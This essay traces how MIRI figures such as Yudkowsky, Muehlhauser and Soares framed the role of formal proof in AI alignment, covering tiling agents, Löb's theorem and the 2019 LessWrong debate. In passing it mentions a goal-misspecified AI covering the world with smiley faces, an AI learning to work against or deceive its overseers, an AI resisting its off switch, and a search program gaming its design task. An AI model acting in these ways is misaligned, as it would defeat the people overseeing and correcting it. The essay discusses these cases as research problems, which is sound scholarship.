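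Later in the conversation, Yudkowsky gave his strongest statement for the understanding reading. He feared failures of "programmer understanding of the AI", not that a superintelligence would misunderstand the world. He imagined an AI whose only way to produce happiness is to make people smile. Its programmers see it make people happy 10,000 times in a row and conclude that it works. Then it gains the power to cover everything with smiley faces, and the happiness stops. The AI's goal has stayed the same, but the programmers were mistaken about what it was. Yudkowsky said that the less transparent an AI's workings, the more likely its programmers were to miss such a problem until it was too late.

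A theorem that rewrites preserve goals would not have helped these programmers, because the goal being preserved was the wrong one. They needed to see what the AI was aiming at. But Yudkowsky expected only about 10% of the work to go into the AI's "meta-utility function", the rule by which it works out what to value. The other 90% would go into stable self-modification, making sure that the rest of the AI kept this rule working as it improved itself.

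Muehlhauser described an approach that relied less on proof. He said that the designers of a Mars mission test some parts statistically, prove certain properties, and build in spare hardware in case cosmic rays cause errors, and that a Friendly AI would need all of this and much more. When Steinhardt said that safety should not rely entirely on theorem-proving software, Muehlhauser replied that even the Mars rover doesn't rely entirely on it.

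### "It definitely won't work"

The same month, Muehlhauser published the post whose title says that proofs are not a guarantee. He began with cryptography, where researchers had long used the phrase "provably secure". In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that anyone who could break his encryption system could also factor a certain large number. Breaking the system is therefore at least as hard as factoring, but nobody has proved that factoring is hard. Ron Rivest, a co-inventor of the RSA cryptosystem, soon noticed that an attacker could break Rabin's system much more easily by tricking the user into decrypting a message the attacker had chosen.

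Sometimes the proof itself is wrong. In 2007 a group of cryptographers published a new digital signature scheme with a four-page proof of a key theorem. Two years later other researchers showed that the scheme was easy to break, and the proof turned out to contain an error.

Muehlhauser concluded that no system could be provably secure "in the strongest sense", because people can never be 100% certain that they have specified the requirements correctly or that their proof has no mistakes. He wrote that the same is true of Friendliness, even if researchers find apparent solutions to every known problem. He expected specification to be harder for Friendliness than for cryptography, because it "involves a heavy dose of philosophy", which humans are notoriously bad at.

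Both doubts apply to any proof about any system, even the textbook's small sorting program, so they don't show that proofs are unimportant for AI. Muehlhauser wrote that formal proofs offer more precision than any other method and are a useful complement to testing, and that, "all else equal", they give people more confidence in a system than they could otherwise have.

Muehlhauser also described proof as necessary, not merely helpful. He said MIRI's message, "especially for something as complex as Friendly AI", was "If we prove it correct, it might work" and "If we don't prove it correct, it definitely won't work."

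The first sentence says that proof is not sufficient, as the title does. The second plainly says that it is necessary, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the post. If failure is certain without a method, that method does more than improve people's confidence. Muehlhauser, the executive director, may have exaggerated for effect, but he called it "our message", thanked Yudkowsky, the founder, for feedback on the post, and closely followed what Yudkowsky had told Karnofsky the year before. So even if he was exaggerating, both men were willing to publish the claim under MIRI's name.

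### The footnotes

In a footnote that makes the slogan much less demanding, Muehlhauser explained that MIRI did not expect "to be able to (or need to)" formally verify an entire AGI. Early AGIs might consist of layers, with only the top control layer designed to be provably correct. This resembles Yudkowsky's willingness to include a learned visual system. On this interpretation, "prove it correct" means something like "prove that the control layer makes its decisions correctly".

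This is far more feasible than verifying the whole system, but it also guarantees less. If a lower layer wrongly reports that a road is clear, the control layer can make a provably correct decision and still hurt someone standing there. MIRI would also need evidence about the other layers, perhaps some of it from testing.

In another footnote, Muehlhauser wrote that MIRI's staff tried to avoid the phrase "provably Friendly" because people so often took it to promise certainty. Critics often accused Yudkowsky of advocating "provably friendly" AGI, but Muehlhauser couldn't find an example of him using those words. If Yudkowsky had used them, he probably meant proofs about the AGI's internal structure, not about "its behavior in the physical world".

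A reader sent Muehlhauser several passages that might have contributed to the confusion, and he added them to the footnote on October 16, 2014. They were the two phrases from October 2008, the December 2008 passage about the only way Yudkowsky could see, and the 2005 comment about long proofs, which Muehlhauser introduced as a clearer explanation of what Yudkowsky tended to mean by "provable".

The passages largely confirm Muehlhauser's guess about what Yudkowsky meant. In three of the four, the proofs concern how an AI changes itself, and Yudkowsky did not explain the fourth. But the passages show that critics had not made up the language. Yudkowsky himself wrote "provably correct Friendly AI", which is very close to the phrase that Muehlhauser couldn't find. The footnote is about whether Yudkowsky promised a proof of good behavior. It does not rebut the claim that MIRI considered proof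 necessary, which Muehlhauser's own slogan would support.

### The 2014 argument on LessWrong

In May 2014, *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) called for formal proof in a more limited sense. Fallenstein and Soares had studied a plausible assumption that would let an AI trust its own reasoning, and found that the AI could also use it to justify "blatantly terrible decisions". With a standard set of mathematical axioms instead, the AI couldn't justify even obviously correct rewrites. They concluded that people should be wary of "intuitively plausible reasoning" until they had seen a formal version that provably worked. This is advice about when researchers should believe an argument, not a claim that nobody should run an AI without a proof.

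That year the question came up again on LessWrong. A reader wrote that MIRI intended to make a "provably friendly" AI, which would require a perfect formal definition of friendliness and then a proof, and that people were unlikely to manage either without error. Someone replied with a link to Muehlhauser's 2013 post and said they wished people would stop repeating this claim. Another reader explained, for anyone who couldn't see how the post's main text refuted the claim, that the relevant disclaimer was in a footnote.

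A critic was unconvinced, saying that all of MIRI's public research seemed to be about formal proof systems and none of it about testing, confining an AI, fail-safe mechanisms, or estimating the probability of failures. The critic asked whether this was a "motte and bailey", a tactic in which someone makes a bold claim, retreats to a safer one when challenged, and then returns to the bold one.

Muehlhauser replied that logic and proof systems were expressive enough for building toy models, which could give researchers "some general insight into the shape of the novel problems". He said that testing and failure analysis required more knowledge of the eventual AGI than anyone had. He guessed that people heard "proof" and "Friendliness" in the same sentence, didn't read the papers, and wrongly concluded that MIRI was trying to build a provably Friendly AI. He wrote that, to his knowledge, "we've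 never claimed that".

This made the critic more suspicious. In the critic's account, MIRI had originally worked on logic because a self-improving AI would be impossible to confine or test, so people had to get it "provably right on the first try". After others criticized this reason, MIRI said that it was doing the same work to gain insight from toy models, and always had been. The critic agreed that the new reason was better, but doubted the judgment of people who change their reasons and still find that what they were already doing is the best thing to do.

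Someone asked where anyone at MIRI had said "provably right on the first try". The critic had quoted several of Yudkowsky's remarks. In one, Yudkowsky described a plan to finish a theory of how self-modifying systems should make decisions, build an AI based on it and switch it on, after which, "if all goes well, we Win". This shows that he meant to have the theory before building the AI, but he doesn't mention a proof that the AI is safe. The passages from 2008 and 2012 would have supported the critic's case better.

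Even those passages would have supported only part of the critic's objection. They give a different reason for wanting proof from the one Muehlhauser gave in 2014, and none of them mentions toy models, but MIRI did not invent the newer reason for this argument. Muehlhauser quoted an earlier comment in which Yudkowsky said that stating "crisp difficulties to work on" was valuable in itself, and that researchers learned more when they could see whether a proof went through. Yudkowsky thought it "neither obvious nor certain" that work on the AI's difficulty in trusting its own proofs would bring anyone closer to a Friendly AI. He still wanted to keep risk from accumulating over many rewrites, and thought "something-like-proof might be relevant" to that. By the time the critic objected, MIRI had two reasons for the same research, and Muehlhauser emphasized the one that was easier to defend.

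In a further reply, the writer, apparently Muehlhauser again, now described MIRI's requirement as a "sufficient guarantee of stably friendly behavior" before anyone took an irreversible step. Meeting it would plausibly require solving several theoretical problems, such as stable self-modification and how an AI could work out indirectly what to value. But the writer did not expect ever to have a definite proof that an AI would remain friendly. Designers of today's safety-critical software have no definite proof that it is safe either, though proofs about particular internal properties give them more assurance.

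One reader asked whether that assurance had a drawback. If MIRI's approach required a fixed utility function, people would lose the ability to tell the AI "stop doing that, it isn't nice". In reply, the reader was asked whether this would work on an AI whose only goal was paperclips. It probably wouldn't, but the reader had in mind an AI that people could train and correct, and with a paperclip maximizer, training and correction have already failed.

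### The denials against the record

Muehlhauser's "we've never claimed that" is accurate if "provably Friendly AI" means an AI with a proof that it will benefit humanity. The passages that he and others collected contain no promise of such a proof, and his 2013 post denies that one could ever be certain. But he was unfair to some people when he guessed that they were confused because they hadn't read the papers. They could have read Yudkowsky's blog posts, Yudkowsky's reply to Karnofsky, or Muehlhauser's own slogan and correctly concluded that MIRI thought an AI would fail without a proof of something.

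The charge of a motte and bailey is partly justified for the same reason. In one post, Muehlhauser made both the safe claim that proofs improve confidence and the bold claim that an AI without them definitely won't work. But a footnote to the bold claim allows the proof to cover only part of the AI, so it differs from the claim that the critic's side attributed to MIRI.

The 2022 statement, apparently by Soares, called it a misconception that pushing for proofs was a key part of MIRI's strategy. That is harder to defend. Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, said that provable self-modification was the only way he could see to build a Friendly AI, and that doom was guaranteed without any proofs. By any ordinary standard, that makes proof a key part of the strategy. One could reply that he was describing what a finished AI would need while MIRI's researchers worked on simplified problems, or that he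 was often writing comments and blog posts, not official plans. But in 2013 Muehlhauser wrote on MIRI's own blog that the need for proof was MIRI's message.

The denial is more believable for the years after that. In Yudkowsky's 2018 rocket dialogue, Beth is just as sure that people who fall short of her standard will fail, but she asks for rigorous reasoning about why a rocket should work in principle, whereas Muehlhauser's 2013 version used the word "prove".

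## What the proofs in MIRI's papers were for

From 2013, MIRI published a series of technical papers that can be used to check what Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser wrote about the need for proof. The papers contain many theorems, but these are about idealized reasoners, often with unlimited time to think. The best-known work is about an AI that wants to build a successor but can't justify trusting it.

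### An agent that acts only on proofs

In June 2013 Yudkowsky announced a 20,000-word draft paper on research he had done with Marcello Herreshoff. Christiano helped refine the work at a MIRI workshop, though he later doubted that the problem mattered much for safety. The announcement, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, describes a "tiling" agent as one that approves the construction of agents very similar to itself, with similar goals. Those agents approve others of the same kind, so the design repeats like tiles on a floor.

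The simplest such agent has a goal and a formal system, T, made up of axioms and rules of inference. It acts only when it has proved in T that the action will achieve the goal. Suppose the goal is to keep a reactor cool. Before opening a valve, the agent has to prove in T that the reactor will stay cool if the valve opens.

The agent now considers handing over to a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same T. It can't work out in advance everything the successor will do, because then the successor wouldn't be any smarter. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who emphasized how hard it is for people to predict agents smarter than themselves. So the agent has to approve the successor by reasoning about how it chooses:

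1. The successor will open a valve only if it has proved in T that the reactor will then stay cool.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. Therefore, whenever the successor opens a valve, the reactor will stay cool.

The agent can establish the first step by reading the successor's code. The second step is harder because, although the agent accepts each theorem of T as it derives it, here it has to prove that all of T's theorems are true, including those that only the successor will ever derive. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* defines trust between such agents as a formal proof that the later agent's conclusions will be true.

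### Löb's theorem

In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved a theorem that blocks the second step. It applies to any formal system that includes basic arithmetic:

If T proves "if P is provable in T, then P", then T proves P.

The formal system T can prove "if T proves S, then S" only if it can already prove the statement S. If T could prove this for every statement, it could prove every statement, including 0 = 1.

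The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself, which arithmetic is expressive enough to construct. Assume that T proves "if P is provable, then P", and let L be the sentence "if L is provable, then P". T can then reason as follows:

- Suppose L is provable. Since T can check proofs mechanically, it can also prove that L is provable.
- L states that if L is provable, then P. By combining these two facts, T can prove P.
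- By the assumption, P is then true.
- So if L is provable, then P. But this is L itself, and T has just proved it.
- L is therefore provable, and P follows.

The agent must therefore refuse to build the successor, even though the successor reasons exactly as the agent does. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle.

The simplest way around the problem is to give the parent a slightly stronger system than its child. Call the original system T0, and let T1 be T0 with an extra axiom that everything T0 proves is true. An agent that uses T1 can approve a successor that uses T0, because the axiom lets it trust the successor's proofs. But it can't approve a successor that uses T1, which would take a still stronger system, T2. An agent that starts with T10 can have ten generations of descendants, each with weaker mathematics than its parent even as the AI improves in other ways.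 The last one uses T0 and can't approve any successor.

In 2016 one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers suggested that this workaround might be good enough, since designers can repeat it to any finite depth. Soares (2016) agreed in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* that such approaches help "in a sense". But he wrote that MIRI wasn't planning to run agents like these and was not "just unwilling to pick a big number". He considered the obstacle a symptom of a more basic problem, that the best models of abstract reasoning break down when a reasoner thinks about itself.

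This reply is good evidence that MIRI's proofs were meant to improve understanding. If MIRI had wanted a theorem-proving AI that could safely rewrite itself a billion times, it could have started the AI with a trillion levels of trust and moved on to other problems. Its researchers kept working because this solution didn't explain how an agent should trust reasoning like its own.

The 2013 paper offered other technical ways around the obstacle, but only for agents that use logic. Yudkowsky thought that agents that assign probabilities raised a more important problem. New information never invalidates a logical proof, but it can lower a probability, so a better-informed successor may have good reason to reject a conclusion on which its parent relied. The paper left this problem open, along with the problem of agents with limited computing power.

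### Risk that does not accumulate

Yudkowsky wanted to use something like proof because independent risks accumulate. Even a 0.1% risk each time an AI rewrites itself makes failure almost certain over 10,000 rewrites. A chain of proofs doesn't accumulate risk in this way. If the axioms are true and the specification is right, the ten-thousandth checked rewrite is as reliable as the first. If either is wrong, any of the rewrites may be bad, but that risk doesn't grow with the number of rewrites.

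Suppose the researchers think there is a 5% chance that they chose the wrong axioms or specification, which is fifty times the risk of a single rewrite in the example above. But after 52 rewrites, the AI that relies on testing has less than a 95% chance of having kept its goals, while the AI that relies on proofs still has a 95% chance after a billion.

The comparison holds only if the proofs have no independent source of error. Yudkowsky argued that an AI would at first rewrite itself inside a computer chip, a highly predictable environment. But even there a cosmic ray can flip a bit, as seL4's developers acknowledge, so every rewrite again carries a small risk. Engineers can reduce that risk with redundant hardware, but not with a better theorem. Yudkowsky also limited his suggestion to "certain particular types of self-modification", such as changes to code that affects how the AI represents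 its goals.

In a LessWrong discussion of this research, a machine-learning researcher doubted that an AI would need to prove its rewrites safe, and suggested using a martingale instead. This is a random process whose expected next value equals its present value. For safety, it is enough that the expected value never falls. Imagine giving the AI a score, X, between 0 and 1, where 0 means a permanent catastrophe, and designing it so that no rewrite lowers the expected value of X. If X starts at 0.95, then however many rewrites follow,

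0.95 ≤ expected value of X ≤ probability of no catastrophe.

The second inequality holds because X is 0 after a catastrophe and at most 1 otherwise. Each rewrite can involve some risk if an expected gain, such as information that will make later rewrites safer, balances that risk.

Defenders of MIRI's research replied that this mostly restated what they wanted, because nobody had said how to define such a score or how to know that a rewrite wouldn't lower its expected value. Testing couldn't rule that out, they argued, because a more capable AI would face situations the tests didn't cover. The researcher answered that restating a problem can be valuable if it suggests new methods. This restatement separates the goal, keeping risk from accumulating, from proof, which is one way to achieve it.

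Another defender of the research considered a human mind running on a computer and making a billion changes to itself. Formally verified proofs were the only way this person knew to be confident enough in most of the changes. But they said they would think the Löbian obstacle less important if someone made a convincing case for relying on ordinary human reasoning. They treated proof as necessary only because they knew of no alternative, much as Yudkowsky had in 2008.

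### A model that nobody meant to build

Yudkowsky wrote that the 2013 paper used first-order logic because it comes with "a lot of useful standard machinery for reflection", meaning tools for reasoning about reasoning. He called the paper "very far off from how a realistic AI would work", but defended it by comparing it to chess. With unlimited computing power, a machine could play perfectly by following every line of play to the end and working backward to find the best move. Knowing this is far from enough to build Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world champion in 1997. But he argued that people who couldn't describe even the unlimited machine would be too confused about chess to build a practical one.

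One commenter on *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* argued that work on any one model of a future AI was very unlikely to be relevant, because there might be 10¹⁰ equally plausible models. The commenter added that a self-improving AI might have as much in common with the Chinese economy, which also improves itself, as with an agent that proves theorems.

Yudkowsky replied that he would be interested in a paper showing how one economy could build another while keeping its basic values fixed. He thought any precise model would help, because researchers could then say exactly what it failed to do. For example, AIXI, the mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent, had helped people like him state formally what they disliked about it. If someone listed five important properties that the tiling design lacked, he would consider that an intended benefit that made the work fully worthwhile.

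This would be an odd way to judge a blueprint. But his defense assumes that insights about one model carry over to others, which the commenter doubted. Many ideas in computer science do carry over, but that doesn't show that the Löbian obstacle is one of them. Yudkowsky wrote that anyone able to build a Friendly AI was by default "not troubled by the Lob problem", since they might resolve it as a side effect of other work.

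Later research partly supports both of them. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) reports that the researcher Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents who reason probabilistically. Armstrong did not show that such agents would tile, but the paper sketches some basic results for agents that maximize expected utility. So the obstacle was at least partly a product of the logical model, but the broader question of when an agent will preserve its own properties was still worth asking in a different model.

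### The 2014 agenda

In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) explained how the work on tiling fitted into MIRI's wider research. They argued that extensive testing and a "gut-level intuition" that an AI will keep working are not enough when mistakes could be catastrophic. In one experiment they cited, a search program trying to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, instead turned tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. The program would not have found this trick in a simulation that included only the features that seemed relevant.

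Soares and Fallenstein therefore wanted developers to have a "formal understanding" of why the system should go on working. They divided this into two parts:

- an understanding of precisely what problem the system is meant to solve; and
- an understanding of precisely why this practical system should solve it.

This resembles the division in formal verification between writing a specification and proving that a program meets it, though Soares and Fallenstein didn't say that the second part had to be a proof. MIRI was working on the first part, and they thought the second would have to wait until people were developing practical systems of this kind.

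They also used chess as an example. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play the game, because a chess position doesn't determine the next move the way one step of a calculation determines the next. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described an ideal solution that searches the tree of possible moves. The full tree is far too large to build, but the ideal solution helps people understand practical shortcuts. For example, a program that counts pieces is estimating what a complete search would find. Nobody has to prove that this estimate is always right to see why it's useful and when it might fail.

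Only one of the agenda's six topics, which Soares and Fallenstein called Vingean reflection, centers on an AI that proves things about other AIs. They expected verification techniques to be able to ensure that a "smart" military drone obeys its rules of engagement, but thought that verifying an artificial general who runs a whole war would be a different problem. They wrote that an AI building something smarter than itself "might use some form of extremely high-confidence reasoning" to check its plans, which "may require something akin to formal verification". Formal logic therefore seemed a good place to start, although practical AI systems would eventually have to reason with uncertainty. They added that many of the obstacles found in formal logic had also appeared in early attempts to combine logic with probability.

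MIRI also studied how to make an AI that accepts correction and how an AI could learn what people value. Soares and Fallenstein thought it "implausible if not impossible" to write out the operators' full intentions in machine-readable form, even for simple tasks. They wanted the AI to learn those intentions from examples and ask when the examples were ambiguous. Without a formal statement of what counts as a good result, it is very difficult to prove that an AI will produce one.

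Other parts of the agenda fit better with the view that MIRI sought provably safe AI. It left out program verification only because many other researchers were already studying it, and Soares and Fallenstein called verification "absolutely crucial" for extremely reliable programs. They also thought it unlikely that anyone could align a smarter-than-human system built from poorly understood heuristics. By 2014, though, they insisted only on theoretical understanding. They wrote that the AI might need to produce proofs itself, whereas in 2008 Yudkowsky had seen no alternative to such proofs.

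### Theorems about cooperation and uncertainty

Some of MIRI's other theorems had no direct connection to verifying an AI. Löb's theorem, for example, can help agents cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose that each player is a program that can read the other's code, and that each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. The programs will cooperate, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. To see why, let P be the statement "both cooperate". If P is provable, each program will find a proof that the other cooperates, so both will cooperate and P will be true. By Löb's theorem, it follows that P is provable, so the programs cooperate.

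Soares and Fallenstein cited work of this kind by Mihály Bárász and colleagues, who found agents that could cooperate robustly without being exploited. Soares and Fallenstein were interested in it as a step toward a theory of good decisions, since a real AI may also deal with others who can predict what it will do.

Two of the three papers that Open Philanthropy's reviewers assessed in 2016 were about uncertainty in mathematics. *Inductive Coherence* gave a way to assign unproved statements probabilities that respect the logical relations between them. If two statements can't both be true, for instance, their probabilities add up to at most 1. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* gave a way to learn from patterns. For example, someone who has seen many digits of π should think a distant digit is as likely to be 5 as 3, even without a proof that the digits are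 evenly distributed.

Soares was interested in the discovery that the simplest ways of achieving the two aims didn't work together, because resolving the conflict led to logical induction. He didn't think either algorithm was particularly interesting in itself. A reviewer complained that searching through all possible proofs would be hopelessly slow. Soares answered that MIRI wasn't looking for practical algorithms. The existing ideal methods couldn't run on any computer, so a method that could run, even extremely slowly, counted as progress.

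Another reviewer found several gaps in the proof of the second paper's main theorem, but suspected that the authors could repair it with considerable effort. Soares admitted that the proof was "a bit lax", and a colleague published clarifications. Karnofsky and Wei Dai had worried in 2012 about discovering such errors after an AI was running. These gaps led only to a correction, because nobody was relying on the theorem to make a machine safe.

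In an email that Soares attached to his comments, Yudkowsky described complicated results as a bad sign. If MIRI's current solution to a problem looked hard, he wrote, this was "a place where we're flailing around" for a slightly better understanding. He preferred the example of Armstrong's proposal for an AI that would be indifferent to whether anyone pressed its off switch, and so would have no reason to prevent or encourage this. The proposal "completely failed to work", but Yudkowsky still thought it was a lot of progress because it turned a vague worry into a problem others could try to solve.

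### The theorem prover

The other paper under review, *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, comes closest to what critics imagined MIRI was doing. HOL, short for "higher-order logic", is a proof assistant, a program that checks formal proofs. The paper implements a reflection principle in HOL, which lets the software infer P from "P is provable" in certain cases. Löb's theorem rules this out in general, but not in every limited form. The paper's stated motivation was programs that update themselves.

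Open Philanthropy's reviewers disagreed about what the paper was for. An outside expert accepted its stated motivation and assessed it as a step toward verifying self-updating programs. The paper was still some way from that goal. It didn't try the method on a self-updating program, and the reviewer could find no working checker inside HOL for the proofs that such a program would need to examine. The reviewer thought the project had a high risk of failure but could be very valuable if it succeeded.

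One of Open Philanthropy's advisers noted that the paper barely discussed AI safety, and reconstructed its argument from MIRI's other statements. In this reconstruction, MIRI imagined a powerful AI that works by "proving theorems about the world", and hoped that studying it would help people understand other kinds of agents. The adviser expected real agents to use logic only when it was helpful, so doubted the problem would arise. Another adviser was skeptical for similar reasons and cited Christiano, but thought there was room for legitimate disagreement because nobody knew what reliable AI reasoners would look like.

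Soares wrote that the first adviser's account more or less matched his views, though he would have emphasized different points. He said that building practical AI systems out of theorem provers was "in no way the goal", and that advanced AI would almost certainly not be based on logic. MIRI's researchers used logic because it was the main tool mathematicians had for representing claims such as "this program outputs 7", and they would happily switch to a better one. He also argued that the problem might remain when agents reason less formally, because a shortcut that approximates a method that wouldn't work probably won't work very well either.

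Soares gave two aims for the project. The first was to test a theoretical idea by turning it into code, which can reveal problems nobody noticed on paper. The second was to encourage the people who build theorem provers to make tools for systems that change over time. He thought they might not otherwise develop what was needed to verify "important properties of safety-critical components of advanced AI systems".

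The second aim supports a modest version of the proof reading. MIRI was paying for work that might help others prove things about parts of an AI, though it did not want an AI made of theorems. It had an intern on a similar project and was advertising for a full-time researcher. This aim resembles the idea in Muehlhauser's 2013 footnote that only an AI's top control layer might be provably correct. It fits less well with the MIRI staff member's impression in 2019 that Soares did not see formal verification as very relevant, although Soares may have changed his mind in those three years.

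Soares, MIRI's executive director, agreed with one of the skeptics that people most likely "won't be able to prove strong claims about the AI systems we build". If MIRI's strategy had required such proofs, he would have expected it to fail. He thought his real disagreement with Open Philanthropy's advisers was about how hard it would be to align an AI without a principled understanding of its reasoning. He considered this understanding nearly indispensable for anyone who wanted "sufficient safety and robustness guarantees".

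### Embedded agency

Demski and his MIRI colleague Scott Garrabrant made a similar denial in *Embedded Agency* (2019). An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about, so it can't hold a complete picture of that world, and it has to predict its own thinking, among other things. Standard theories such as AIXI put the agent outside the world, like someone playing a video game. Tiling agents belong to the same area of research, because an agent that builds its successor has to reason about something much like itself.

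Demski and Garrabrant wrote that they were "certainly not" imagining future AI systems written in second-order logic, a formal language that can make statements about all the properties of things as well as about the things themselves. Nor were they predicting that an AI would cause a disaster because it was "bad at counterfactuals". The suggestion about logic was less far-fetched than they made it sound, since MIRI had supported work on reflection in HOL, whose logic is even more expressive. But when Soares explained that work in 2016, he didn't claim that an advanced AI would run on it.

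MIRI's researchers hoped that future developers would be able to understand their systems, "analyze their internal properties", and be confident about how those systems would behave, without relying heavily on trial and error. They said this research differed from most other alignment work as science differs from engineering.

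## Does asking for understanding come to the same as asking for proof?

Even if MIRI wanted understanding, a critic can argue that it asks for understanding so exact that only an AI with a proof of safety would qualify. It is hard to say what other than a theorem would give developers the confidence Demski and Garrabrant hoped for.

People argued about this in the August 2019 LessWrong discussion where a questioner, apparently Shah, separated the normative claim about proof from the empirical one. Three defenders of mathematical approaches answered, apparently Abram Demski of MIRI and the alignment researchers Vanessa Kosoy and John Wentworth, and each wanted proofs for a different reason. Only Demski worked at MIRI, so the other two are better evidence of where a demand for exact understanding leads than of what MIRI demanded.

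### Proving the supporting claims

Demski did not expect anyone to prove that an AI will be beneficial. But he distrusted testing, because an AI's behavior might change abruptly around the human level, once it could understand its own training and goals. He saw no way to make good guesses about very capable systems "except through mathematical analysis".

Shah objected that proof and experiment are not the only options. People who study evolution often reason without either, and an important paper on mesa-optimizers, which are trained systems that search for ways to achieve goals of their own, also used neither. Demski agreed that he had set up a false choice. But he thought that while a rough argument could show that an AI is dangerous, it could not show that one is safe to switch on. For that he wanted a few assumptions, each very likely to be true, that together would rule out catastrophe.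 Proofs would establish some of the supporting claims, such as a limit on how often a learning system makes certain kinds of error.

This is close to the safety story in Yudkowsky's security dialogue, with theorems for some of the steps. A rough calculation shows what the theorems add. Suppose an argument for safety rests on five assumptions, each 99% likely to be true, and takes 200 steps of informal reasoning, each with a 0.1% chance of containing a mistake. Then:

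- the chance that some assumption is false is at most 5 × 1% = 5%;
- the chance that some step is mistaken is at most 200 × 0.1% = 20%.

These limits hold even if the errors are related. A machine-checked proof removes almost all of the 20% but none of the 5%. If the argument took only ten steps, mistakes in reasoning would add at most 1%, and a careful reader could do nearly as well as the proof checker. So asking for understanding comes closest to asking for proof when the argument for safety is long. MIRI hoped for a short argument, because Yudkowsky expected the techniques in a safe AI to be simple at their core.

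Kosoy gave proof a larger role. She hoped for a mathematical theory of AI and a model of the particular AI in which people could prove that it is safe. Evidence for the model's assumptions would come from experiments, neuroscience, the history of evolution and physics. Ideally, formal verification would then show that the theorem held for the actual code, with a looser match between model and code as "Plan B". The proof could rely on a precisely stated conjecture that mathematicians trust but haven't proved. She wanted a theory because she thought that experiments on today's AI don't show how to extrapolate to a superintelligence, and that by the time people can experiment on a superintelligence it will probably be too late.

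Kosoy came closer than anyone else in the discussion to proposing an outcome theorem, though hers would be about a model of the AI. Shah thought the proposal very optimistic. Kosoy claimed that an AI without such a proof was fairly likely to cause a catastrophe, but not that it was almost certain to. Muehlhauser's 2013 slogan, that an unproved AI "definitely won't work", was more extreme, although he expected to prove much less about the AI than she did.

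Shah partly conceded Demski's point. He thought people would almost certainly deploy AGI with less confidence than Demski wanted, whatever alignment researchers did, so he didn't find the claim that they should have that much confidence very useful. But he said that if the decision were his and he accepted that claim, he would agree that reaching the desired confidence required proofs of supporting claims. He argued for relying on observation because an AI that works against people must at some point learn that doing so is worthwhile, and people could notice it learning this. He agreed that this argument couldn't give anyone more than 99% confidence.

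A leading skeptic therefore accepted that a strict enough standard of safety requires some proofs. This supports the critics' case only if MIRI's standard was that strict. Demski's apparently was, but Yudkowsky was later willing to accept a 50% risk, which is a far weaker standard.

### Missing proofs as a symptom

Wentworth did accept the empirical claim. He compared a powerful AI to an unfriendly genie. Even if someone has an intuitive argument that a wish is safe and has tested it a few times, a genie smarter than they are can still find a loophole. He thought loopholes were hard to rule out mostly for conceptual reasons, because nobody can yet say rigorously what it means for a physical system to "want" something. He expected that once researchers had solved such problems, a team of experts could reliably produce the guarantees in a year or two.

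Shah thought this underestimated how hard proof is, because a proof has to cover every situation, not just the one being tested. Someone watching Alice and Bob talk might be able to tell whether Bob is manipulating her, but proving that he will never manipulate anyone seems impossible.

Wentworth answered that proving a sorting program correct relies on an insight into what it means for a list to be in order, not on going through every possible list. The programmer needed much the same insight to write the program. In the *Software Foundations* example, the rule for where to insert each number is also the reason the theorem is true. Wentworth expected that people who understood alignment equally well could design an AI to pass the relevant checks by construction.

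Shah asked whether Wentworth thought people without proofs were doomed because they would have no other source of confidence. Wentworth replied that proofs themselves played a fairly minor role and that he saw them as "evidence of understanding". If nobody can prove anything important about an AI, its builders probably don't understand it well enough to predict whether it is safe. Similarly, a student who can't answer an exam question probably hasn't learned the material, even though writing down the answer teaches the student very little.

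If Wentworth is right, someone who cares only about understanding will still refuse to run an AI that nobody can prove things about. People who want proof and people who want understanding would then reject the same AIs for different reasons. But this holds only if people who understand a system can usually prove the important facts about it, and often they can't. In Soares and Fallenstein's example, chess programmers understand why counting pieces is useful without having a theorem about it.

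Shah also pointed out that engineers test rockets in wind tunnels and crash cars on purpose. Wentworth replied that engineers first design a system to be safe based on the principles that govern it, then use tests to catch phenomena they overlooked and simple mistakes, such as mixing up units. They also allow a safety factor, such as making a beam twice as strong as it needs to be. Wentworth argued that nobody can do this with an AI because nobody knows which quantity to double.

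This is a good argument for understanding, but not for proof. Engineers use safety factors because their calculations may be wrong, and a beam with twice the necessary strength is reassuring even though nobody has proved that it will hold. If AI researchers knew which quantity needed a similar margin, they would have met much of Wentworth's demand without proving a theorem.

Shah thought the best argument for insisting on proof was that nothing else gives confidence against an intelligent adversary, and he considered this somewhat true in computer security. But people might become confident in other ways that an AI won't turn into an adversary. If they had much better tools for reading a network's inner workings, they could give the AI a hypothetical situation where it has a lot of power and see what it would aim for. They could also see whether it checks if it can deceive them. The programmers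 in Yudkowsky's smiley-face story needed this kind of information.

Shah added that he can board a flight successfully without a proof or trial and error. Another participant agreed that people underrate this sort of confidence, but replied that nobody knows what justifies it, so it might fail for an AI far more intelligent than humans even if it works well for flights and early AGI.

### Momentum and fitness

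The dispute between Shah and Wentworth reflected a disagreement about concepts. Shah doubted that "deception", "aligned" or "want" had clean formal definitions that would allow a perfect checker. He thought people could reliably recognize extreme cases even if borderline ones were unclear, which would make testing easy and proof very difficult. Both connected this disagreement to an earlier argument about "realism about rationality".

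Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" in September 2018, according to *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page on the debate. He compared intelligence with momentum and evolutionary fitness. Momentum has a precise equation, and physicists can prove things about it. Biology makes little sense without fitness, but no biologist can write a simple equation for it in terms of more basic traits, because it depends on an organism's whole body, genes and environment. A realist about rationality expects intelligence to be more like momentum, but Ngo expected it to be more like fitness, since animal brains and neural networks are both messy. He linked this view to his skepticism about MIRI's kind of research.

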